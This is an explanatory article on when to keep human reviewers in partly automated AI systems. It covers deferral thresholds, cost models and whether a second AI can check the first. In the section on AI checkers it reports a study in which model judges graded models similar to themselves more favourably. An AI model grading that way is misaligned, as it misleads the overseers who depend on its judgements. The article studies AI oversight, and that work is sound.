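# When to keep human reviewers in partly automated AI systems

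## What a human review layer is, and what partial automation changes

A human review layer is a stage at which people check, approve, correct or overturn the outputs or decisions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Reviewers may be radiologists who confirm a machine's reading of a scan, clerks who sign off benefits decisions, or contractors who recheck posts that software has marked as harmful. Engineers and lawyers often call this having a "human in the loop". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

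Review layers cost money, and the case for them looks weaker as the AI improves and reviewers find less to change. Whether an organisation should then keep, reduce or remove its reviewers depends first on where in the process they work and what their purpose is.

### Where reviewers sit

Reviewers usually work at one of four points, and the point determines which errors they can see.

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The Australian state of Queensland uses roadside cameras with image recognition to spot drivers who hold a phone or wear no seatbelt. According to Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 (several can come from the same photograph, so this is not a count of vehicles). A person at the company that runs the cameras checks each possible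 offence, and a person at the state revenue office checks it again before the office issues a fine. According to the trade press report *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* (iTnews), the office issued 114,000 fines that year, and the AI cut the number of cases needing human review by 98 percent. People at both stages see only what the AI has flagged, so they can prevent wrongful fines but can't catch offences the AI missed. The auditors credited the transport department for the human review but still told it to assess how complete and effective its safeguards are.

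A second arrangement is deferral, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. The share it decides alone is its coverage. EDPS gives the example of a system that checks claims for welfare benefits and passes a claim to an official when, say, the income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. Deferral works only to the extent that the system can identify cases it is unfit to decide, and a wrong decision made with high confidence never reaches the reviewer. EDPS also points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a mechanism for handing the case over.

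In a sampling audit, people check a random sample of decisions after they are made. A company whose software approves staff expense claims might check the receipts for one claim in ten each month. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also mentions 10 percent as an example, and recommends that the sample include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The audit comes too late to prevent any particular mistake, and it misses most of them. But a random sample will include some of the errors that the system made with high confidence, which deferral does not send to a reviewer.

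The last position is appeal, where the person affected requests the review, as when a driver disputes the fine and an official looks at the photograph again. Appeal takes little staff time because staff review only the cases that someone contests, but this also means it fails when people don't know there is something to contest. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a fraud detection system called MIDAS that sent questionnaires to mailboxes the recipients often did not monitor. When recipients didn't answer, the system went on to take money from their tax refunds and wages, even though no official had looked at the case.

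Organisations can combine these positions, and the Queensland cameras already have two rounds of approval. EDPS considers review before the output takes effect the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. Even then, some harm may come before the review, as when police arrest a suspect on a system's identification and release them once an officer has looked properly.

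### What reviewers are for

The Michigan case comes from *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), which lists nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in an automated process. Besides accuracy, these include respecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down, and preserving human jobs, which the paper calls the "warm body" role. Four purposes matter most for an organisation deciding how many reviewers to employ.

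The most obvious reason to have a human reviewer is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues divide these into outputs that are simply wrong, outputs that are right in general but wrong for the person concerned, and outputs that fit the data but reproduce a bias in it. Their example of the second kind is a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. An example of the first kind is MIDAS, where a later audit found that 93 percent of fraud findings were erroneous. Where a human reviewer had taken part, the figure was 44 percent, which is still too high to easily call the process a success. The
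difference between the two figures does not measure what the reviewers contributed, since nothing indicates that the agency divided the cases at random.

A reviewer may also be there to make a decision legally valid. EU data protection law has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on those rules, interprets as processing without meaningful human intervention. Intervention is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Review that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome is nominal review. A clear example is Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the algorithm,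 but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

A named reviewer is also a convenient person to hold responsible when a decision goes wrong. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had allowed control of the steering to pass from one station to another without either helmsman realising it. Crootof and colleagues recount that the Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this kind of blame "scapegoating" and observes that the failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements often lie outside the human's control. It is fair to hold a reviewer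 responsible only if they had the power and the means to prevent what went wrong.

The remaining purpose is to show the organisation how the AI is failing. The EDPS checklist recommends that institutions record and analyse every override, track how often reviewers detect errors, and use complaints from affected people when they retrain or update the system. EDPS also concludes that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should not be in production until its owners have dealt with the risks. A long list of corrections is therefore evidence that the reviewers are useful and that the system is deficient.

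These purposes call for different amounts of review. Reviewers who are meant to stop harmful errors must look at every case that might contain one, but a decent random sample is enough to learn how the AI fails. If the purpose is to make someone responsible, one person may be enough, provided that person can halt the system. An organisation that hasn't decided which purpose its reviewers serve cannot tell whether they are serving it, and Crootof and colleagues find that lawmakers who require a human rarely specify a purpose either.

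### Tasks and cases, not whole jobs

Partial automation means that AI does some of the tasks or cases and people do the rest. A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, reads the claim, checks the policy, estimates the damage, decides what to pay and explains the decision to the customer. The insurer can divide this job by task, so that AI reads every claim and checks every policy while the handler does everything else. It can also divide it by case, so that AI handles broken windscreen claims from start to finish and leaves house fire claims entirely to the handler. Most real arrangements will mix the two.

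"The AI does most of it" is a statement about volume. Software could settle nineteen in every twenty claims while the twentieth accounts for most of the money and nearly all of the disputes. Automation also changes the work that remains. Queensland's Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, told a parliamentary committee that public servants sometimes move from doing a task themselves to relying on a system and checking whether its outputs are suitable (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). This checking did not exist in the same form before the automation, so a list of the old tasks that AI has taken over will leave it out.

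The worry that automation leaves people the hardest part of the work goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where normal running might be automatic while start-up and emergencies remained manual. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Automating the easy tasks can make the difficult ones harder, because the operator used the easy ones for practice. Skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently the less often they need it. An expert who has spent months watching a machine may be a beginner again when they have to take over, which is when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

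Monitoring an automated system is also hard, and Bainbridge called the job "very boring but very responsible". She cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. If the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator also cannot check in real time that each decision is correct, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

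Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to office work. A loan reviewer doesn't have to act within seconds, as someone stabilising a reactor does, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Her points about skill and attention apply better. A clerk who sees only the unusual cases may lose the sense of what an ordinary one looks like, and it is hard to read a decision with suspicion after several hundred correct ones in a row. She also reported a concern that the people monitoring automated systems in her day relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would not have. If that is also true of clerks, a review layer that works this year may work less well once the people who used to do the job by hand have retired.

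### Errors, catches and false corrections

Three rates help measure how well a review layer works. The AI's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The reviewer's false correction rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

People tend to forget that human reviewers also make false corrections, changing right answers to wrong ones. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues*, a trade magazine column, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier experiments) by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which AI alone was substantially better at detecting fake hotel reviews than AI with a person in the loop. When the person makes the final decision, the combination can do worse than AI alone only if the person changes more right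 answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Automation bias, by contrast, lowers the catch rate. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case deserves, and experiments have found it in experienced radiologists as well as in novices. The records don't show the drop, because a file that the reviewer approved out of habit looks exactly like one that the reviewer read.

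### Three questions with separate answers

Most arguments about removing reviewers mix together three questions that need separate answers, based on different kinds of evidence: whether review catches errors, which tests and audits can show; whether the law requires it, which depends on the rules on automated decisions; and whether the reviewer's job is protected, which depends on employment law and the contract.

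Human review can add more errors than it removes, as in this invented example. A lender uses AI to decide 10,000 small-loan applications a month, and a reviewer, Marta, approves every decision before it goes out. She handles about 500 files a working day, or roughly one a minute. The AI gets 4 percent of the decisions wrong, which is 400. The lender tests Marta and finds that she catches 15 percent of these errors, which is 60, and wrongly changes 1 percent of the 9,600 correct decisions, which is 96. At this pace, her review increases the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 436.

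Suppose also that the law entitles anyone refused a loan to a decision in which a person has genuinely taken part. Then the lender cannot abolish human review, whatever the test found. Keeping the current review process is also legally risky, because one minute per file may well be too little to count as genuinely taking part.

Neither answer settles whether the lender may dismiss Marta. If a rule requires some person to take part, the lender might comply by giving the refusals to a senior credit officer instead of Marta. If no law required review and the lender were right to stop it, employment law could still oblige the lender to consult Marta, look for other work for her, or prove redundancy, meaning that it no longer needs as many people to do that work. Courts have begun to hear such disputes, including a dismissal case in Hangzhou, China.

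With different facts, the answers are reversed. If Marta gets forty doubtful files a day and has time to read them, but works in a country where no law requires a human reviewer and her employer can dismiss her with a month's notice, she may well catch most of the errors.

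## Listing what the AI has taken over and what is left

A decision about whether to keep reviewers should start from a list of the work they do. Discussions usually start from the share of cases the AI now settles, which leaves out much of that work.

### The task inventory

The reviewers themselves are the best source for the list. Job descriptions tend to date from before the automation, and case-management software often records only work that ends in a decision. Whoever compiles the list should sit with several reviewers while they work and ask them to keep a log, for about two weeks, of everything else they do.

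Each task then gets a line that records who does it now, how many staff hours it takes, the AI's coverage, and the AI's error rate on the cases it settles alone. To find the error rate, people have to decide a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answers. A supplier's accuracy figure can't replace this check because it describes other customers' cases and usually includes the ones the AI would have passed to a person.

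The table shows the inventory for a fictional travel insurer. Its ten reviewers used to approve every decision the AI proposed, but the AI now settles some claims alone. Delay and luggage claims make up 80 percent of the total, so overall coverage is 70 percent.

| Task | Who does it now | AI's coverage | Error rate on claims the AI settles | Staff hours a week before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
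| Deciding delay and luggage claims | Mostly the AI | 85% | 1.5% | 160 |
| Deciding medical claims | Mostly staff | 10% | 12% | 120 |
| Answering appeals | Staff | None | – | 30 |
| Deciding claims the policy does not foresee | Staff | None | – | 15 |
| Spotting new kinds of fraud | Staff | None | – | 10 |
| Labelling claims for retraining | Staff | None | – | 15 |

The last four tasks take 70 of the team's 350 hours, but a throughput report would barely show them. An appeal may appear as one closed case, or not at all if the original claim was already counted, yet the reviewer has to reread the file, call the hospital and explain the outcome to an angry customer.

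Gaps in the rules are easy to overlook because reviewers fill them informally. For example, when an airline goes bankrupt while its passengers are abroad, it may be unclear whether a policy that covers "delay" applies to a flight that will never leave. A reviewer asks the underwriter, and the answer becomes the rule for the next hundred claims. The AI has no past decisions of this kind to learn from, but it will still settle the claim if its confidence happens to be high.

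New kinds of harm often show up only when cases are compared. A reviewer might notice that the same clinic's letterhead has appeared on six claims this week, even though each claim looks fine by itself. An AI that decides claims one at a time will miss this unless somebody has built a separate check for it.

Labels are the correct answers that engineers use to retrain and test the AI. When reviewers decided every claim, their decisions also supplied the labels. Once the AI settles most claims alone, reviewers label only the claims it passes to them, which aren't typical, so someone also has to label a random sample of the claims the AI settled.

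### How the AI chooses the cases it hands over

The organisation can change coverage by moving the threshold, the confidence score above which the AI keeps a case. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are any good, leaves fewer errors among the cases the AI keeps. The curve of error rate against coverage shows this trade-off for every threshold.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such a curve for a language model on 1,218 test prompts. The model got 7.3 percent of its answers wrong overall, but only 2.6 percent of the 80 percent it was most confident about. A reviewer who read only the least confident fifth would have seen 64 of the 89 errors. The most confident 35 percent contained no errors, though with only 427 answers the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent. *READY or Not* (2026), a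 paper on AI agents in companies, assesses a point on the curve by reliability, oversight and cost together. This is sensible because anyone can raise coverage by accepting more errors.

The classical rule for setting the threshold is the reject option, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In its simplest form, the rule is that the AI should hand over a case when its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs fifty times as much as a review, the ratio is 0.02, and the AI should keep only the cases where it is at least 98 percent likely to be right.

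Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty and ignores how accurate the reviewer is on the particular case. Suppose the AI is 70 percent likely to be right about each of two claims. One depends on a doctor's handwriting, which reviewers read correctly 95 percent of the time, and the other on a pattern of exchange rates, where reviewers are right only 60 percent of the time. The rule treats both claims the same, although sending the exchange-rate claim to a reviewer makes an error more likely than leaving it to the AI.

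"Learning to defer" trains the AI to hand over the cases where the person does better. Madras and colleagues proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and tested it with three types of human decision-maker with different strengths and weaknesses. At every deferral rate, the system that learned to defer was more accurate than one that rejected cases without considering the person, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone.

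Mozannar and Sontag then gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They train a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to the expert, using only samples of the expert's past decisions. In the standard set-up, "defer" is an extra possible answer with its own cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes a general version of that cost as α + β when the expert gets the case wrong and β when the expert gets it right, where β is the cost of consulting the expert. Training balances this cost against the AI's own errors.

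A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it in this way. It can instead use the two-stage method described in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), which keeps the model fixed and learns only the hand-over rule from data. The paper warns that such rules often send most cases to a few of the experts, which in an office would overload some reviewers and leave the rest with little to do.

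It is unclear whether a learned rule for deferring cases is worth the extra effort. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* compared one with a plain confidence threshold and detected no difference in combined accuracy at any deferral rate. That test passed cases to a larger language model, and a learned rule may gain more when the cases go to a person with quite different strengths. But the rule then needs data about that person, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) calls the need for extensive labelled data on how experts decide a significant practical barrier. A person's reliability also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work assumes fixed reliability, and they propose a rule that uses the reviewer's recent results to adapt to fatigue. A team of ten should probably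 start with a plain threshold and adopt a more complex rule only if it does better on the team's own cases.

### Why 70 percent coverage does not remove 70 percent of the work

Suppose the insurer's ten reviewers did nothing but decide claims, and the AI now settles 70 percent of those claims. Because the AI settles the easy ones, the rest take longer to review. If they take twice as long as the old average, the insurer needs 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 6 reviewers, rather than the 3 it would need if every claim took the same time.

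The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time per case. If the remaining claims take three times as long, the insurer needs 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9 reviewers, and at three and a third times as long it needs all 10. The insurer can estimate the time per case before changing anything by running the AI over last year's claims, picking out those that fall below the threshold, and looking up how long reviewers spent on them. This estimate may be slightly low, because a person who handles difficult claims all day, with no easy ones in between, may slow down.

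The sum needs correcting because the inventory shows that reviewers spent only 280 of their 350 weekly hours deciding claims. That is the work of eight reviewers, and the AI has taken over none of the other two reviewers' work. If the remaining claims take twice as long as average, the insurer needs 0.3 × 2 × 8 + 2 = 6.8 reviewers. If they take three times as long, it needs 9.2. Rechecking one in twenty of the claims the AI settles adds less than a fifth of one person's time, since those claims are quick to review. Seven people can therefore do the work if the remaining claims take twice as long, but with hardly any slack for holidays or illness. Whether the insurer may dismiss the other three depends on employment law.

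### When a second AI can do the checking

The insurer could try to save more by having a second AI check the first. This works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, because a checker that makes the same mistake as the first AI will approve it.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much errors overlap among three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match), and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

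If two AIs each get a share *p* of decisions wrong and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong on a share *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Suppose the insurer has a second AI check 10,000 yes-or-no decisions made by the first, and each AI gets 8 percent wrong, or 800. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 64, so the second AI would disagree with 92 percent of the first AI's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 476, and the second AI would disagree with only about 40 percent of the first AI's errors. It would also disagree with about 324 correct decisions, as many as the errors it flags, and someone would have to work out which AI is right each time. A second AI of this kind can help choose cases for a person to read, but agreement between the two AIs doesn't show that a decision is correct.

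Two large studies had found the same pattern in older models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. This happened 60 percent of the time on the Helm leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), against 33 percent by chance, and 42 percent of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

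Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. When nine models marked other models' answers, all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51.

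A serious objection is that two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the Kim study, so the paper partly corrects his own earlier work. But the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so it would treat a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation holds for Helm. For Hugging Face, they concluded that some shared structure remains, apparently related to who built the models.

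Difficulty looks less important when researchers measure it in other ways. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human labellers, explained only 7 percent of that gap, or 14 percent with finer categories. Since people disagreed about many of these items, some of the models' "errors" are minority opinions. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the failures of weaker models, and on the same kind of test, accounting for it hardly changed the correlation between leading models.

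The cause matters less to the insurer than to the researchers, since an error that both AIs make goes through whether they share a blind spot or the claim is hard. The cause still affects the remedy, because a different checker can help with a shared blind spot, while a person may also get a hard claim wrong.

Adding more AIs helps little. Kohli calculates that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation of their errors. With the correlation Kohli found, 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right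 on 98.4 percent, but majority voting could not identify which one. However, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, still outperformed each of its members.

Choosing a checker that is unlike the system it checks helps more. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, though the small ones were also much less accurate. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that wrote the pieces plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for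 two reviews by the original model. Song's result is weak evidence, since Song could not verify some of the records and two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

People may differ from one another in their mistakes more than AIs do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. These figures compare AIs with AIs and people with people, so they don't directly measure how much a reviewer's mistakes overlap with an AI's. The insurer can find out by giving its reviewers and the proposed checker the same set of known AI errors and counting what each finds.

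### How the inventory can mislead

The insurer's AI settles 7,000 of every 10,000 claims and gets 126 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.8 percent. Only 200 of the 7,000 are medical claims, but 24 of those are wrong, a rate of 12 percent. Medical claims are too few for this to show in the average. If the AI passes all of them to a person, the share of claims it settles falls only from 70 to 68 percent. A subgroup with a high error rate is harder to find when the inventory doesn't list it separately, as with claims with documents in Greek or claims from people over eighty. To find such subgroups, the insurer has to break down the error rate by every characteristic that might plausibly matter and enlarge the sample where a group is small.

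Confidence scores can also be useless or misleading for choosing which cases to send to reviewers. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) compared language models' accuracy on all questions with their accuracy on those they were most confident about. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7 percent overall to 98.7 percent on its most confident 30 percent of answers, as it must for a confidence threshold to work. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3 to 55.1 percent, so a threshold would have sent reviewers its more accurate answers and let the less accurate ones through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was flat across confidence levels, so sending reviewers its low-confidence answers would have been no better than choosing answers at random.

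Sometimes the score can be repaired by calibrating it, which means adjusting it to match how often the answers are correct. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a language model's raw probabilities were so bunched together that almost no cases could pass a threshold that guaranteed 95 percent accuracy. A calibrated score let 42 percent of cases pass at the same standard. The insurer should therefore draw the curve from its own claims before it picks a threshold, and should not assume that "95 percent confident" means 95 percent correct.

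Even a good curve describes only the cases used to build it. A new airline compensation rule or a new type of forged receipt can cause errors that the AI's confidence score does not reflect, so the deferral rate stays steady while errors rise. An update to the underlying model can suddenly shift all the scores. The insurer should therefore date every error rate in the inventory and measure it again on a fresh random sample, both at regular intervals and whenever the rules, forms or model change. It should do the same for staff hours, because claims that took twice the average time in spring may take three times as long by autumn, and seven reviewers would then be too few.

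## Calculating what a reviewer adds

To find out whether reviews are worth the cost, an organisation has to compare what reviewers save by catching errors with the cost of their wages and their own mistakes. An estimate that the work needs seven reviewers doesn't include this comparison.

### The value of one review

A hypothetical company uses AI to read suppliers' invoices and approve them for payment, and a clerk then reviews each invoice. The company could instead let every AI decision stand.

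The AI is wrong in a share *p* of the cases the clerk reviews. The clerk's catch rate is *h*, so a share *p* × *h* of reviews catch an error, and each catch saves the company *L*, the loss from an error left standing. The AI is right in the other 1 − *p* of cases. The clerk wrongly changes a share *f* of those, and each wrong correction costs the company *M*, perhaps because it pays a supplier late. Every review also costs *c*, whether or not it changes anything. The average value of one review is therefore

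*V* = *p* × *h* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* − *c*

Setting *V* to zero and moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*h* × *L* + *f* × *M*) = *f* × *M* + *c*, so

break-even error rate = (*f* × *M* + *c*) / (*h* × *L* + *f* × *M*)

If the AI errs less often than this, reviewing every case costs more than it saves.

Suppose the AI gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, and the clerk catches 40 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct invoices. An uncaught error costs €500 on average, a wrong correction costs €100, and a review costs €2, or about three minutes of staff time. These figures are invented too. Catching errors saves an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 500 = €4.00 per review, and wrong corrections cost 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = €0.98. After subtracting the cost of the review, *V* = 4.00 − 0.98 − 2.00 = €1.02. The break-even error rate is 3 / 201, or about 1.5 percent.

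*L* should be the loss that remains if nobody reviews the invoice. An underpaid supplier will usually complain, so the company would correct that error anyway, but an overpaid one may keep quiet. *c* should include the cost of passing unclear cases to a manager. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lists this outcome of review separately from catching an error, missing one and wrongly changing a correct output.

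Counting errors without weighing their costs can give the wrong answer. Marta, the loan reviewer in the earlier example, caught 60 errors and added 96. But if a missed error costs €500 and a wrong correction €100, her catches save €30,000 and her mistakes cost €9,600. Her reviews would be worth doing as long as each cost less than €2.04.

Assuming that reviewers are always right also makes review look more worthwhile than it is. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes this assumption deliberately, to keep reviewer error from obscuring the effects it studies. With a perfect reviewer, the break-even rate is *c* / *L*, as in Chow's rule, which for the invoices is 0.4 percent instead of 1.5. A company that made this assumption would keep reviewing every invoice at error rates between 0.4 and 1.5 percent, where review loses money.

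The catch rate and the false correction rate also tend to rise together, since a more suspicious reviewer objects to more of everything. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed twelve experts an AI's scores for teaching videos, including 26 planted errors, and asked how far they agreed with each score. Given a planted error and a correct score chosen at random, one could use the experts' ratings to tell which was which about 77 percent of the time. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook assumption, experts this good would have to object to about 10 percent of the correct scores to catch 40 percent of the errors. If the clerk were no better, and changed every invoice he objected to, the break-even rate would be 5.7 percent. He should do better, because checking an amount against an invoice is less subjective than judging a lesson, but the company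 has to measure both rates to know.

### When the AI improves

Now suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate to 0.5 percent. The clerk used to see about one error per 50 invoices and now sees about one per 200, and his catch rate drops to 20 percent. Each review is then worth €0.50 − €1.00 − €2.00 = −€2.50. Reviewing 10,000 invoices a month leaves the company about €25,000 a month worse off than reviewing none. Even if the clerk still caught 40 percent of the errors, each review would lose about €2.

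Experiments on visual search give some reason to expect the catch rate to drop. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, although their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change. In some earlier experiments it cites, the share of targets missed rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Training doesn't seem to prevent this, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

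These results don't apply directly to invoices. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which office reviewers seldom do. When misses rise from 10 to 40 percent, the catch rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, a smaller relative drop than in the example. False alarms also usually become rarer along with catches, which reduces the cost of wrong corrections. But even if the clerk made no wrong corrections, each review would still lose €1.50.

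Paying reviewers for accuracy can become more expensive as the error rate, *p*, falls. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) modelled reviewers who choose how much effort to make and catch more errors when they try harder. If the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct result, the minimum payment needed to sustain a given effort is proportional to 1 / *p*, because a reviewer who accepts everything is nearly always right. A fall in the error rate from 2 to 0.5 percent therefore quadruples that minimum. The cost of more elaborate pay schemes based only on accuracy also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

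Their remedy is to plant errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. Employers can also use the planted errors to measure the catch rate. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, and its cost no longer grows as the AI improves. The model leaves out wrong corrections. It also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, so it probably exaggerates how quickly a conscientious clerk would stop reading. Still, *h* and *c* are not independent, and an employer who cuts the cost of a review may also cut the catch rate.

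If every invoice were equally likely to be wrong, *V* would be the same for all of them, and the company should review either all or none. Factory inspectors call this the all-or-none rule, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces it to the management writer W. Edwards Deming. The rule holds only under certain conditions, and it fails when the company can tell which invoices are riskier.

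### Reviewing only where it pays

Suppose the least confident 5 percent of the improved AI's decisions have an error rate of 6 percent. Errors are common enough there to keep the clerk alert, so we assume he still catches 40 percent of them. Each review is then worth 12.00 − 0.94 − 2.00 = €9.06. This group also contains 60 percent of all errors, since its errors affect 0.3 percent of all invoices (5 percent × 6 percent) and the overall error rate is 0.5 percent.

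| Design, for 10,000 invoices a month | Reviews | Errors caught | Value of one review | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, review every invoice | 10,000 | 80 of 200 | €1.02 | €10,200 |
| Improved AI, review every invoice | 10,000 | 10 of 50 | −€2.50 | −€24,950 |
| Improved AI, review the least confident 5 percent | 500 | 12 of 50 | €9.06 | €4,530 |

The clerk now catches more errors with a twentieth of the reviews. The result doesn't depend much on the invented catch rate, because these reviews would cover their cost even if he caught only about 10 percent of the errors. Doubtful invoices take longer to check, but a review could cost up to €11 and still be worthwhile. However, a false correction rate above about 10 percent would eliminate the gain.

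The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing how many cases to review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the cheapest policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, largest first, until the review budget runs out or the next review would save nothing. In the paper's environmental case study, reviewers had to be about 93 percent accurate to break even.

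Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective review by asking members of the public to judge whether short factual statements were true, after showing them the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o had assigned. When the AI was fairly confident, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. They trusted their own information too much, and spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. Participants were clearly more accurate than the AI on the statements it was most uncertain about.

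In a second experiment, participants who judged every statement with the AI's advice were right 72.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone, at about 73.3 percent. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9 percent. This was a small gain over the AI alone, and it took 55 percent less human time per statement than having people judge every one.

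Such gains can run out as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design still sent some statements to people, but it was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Professional fact-checkers might add more than the online volunteers did, but the researchers didn't test them. For the invoice company, the gain would run out when the error rate in the least confident 5 percent falls below 1.5 percent.

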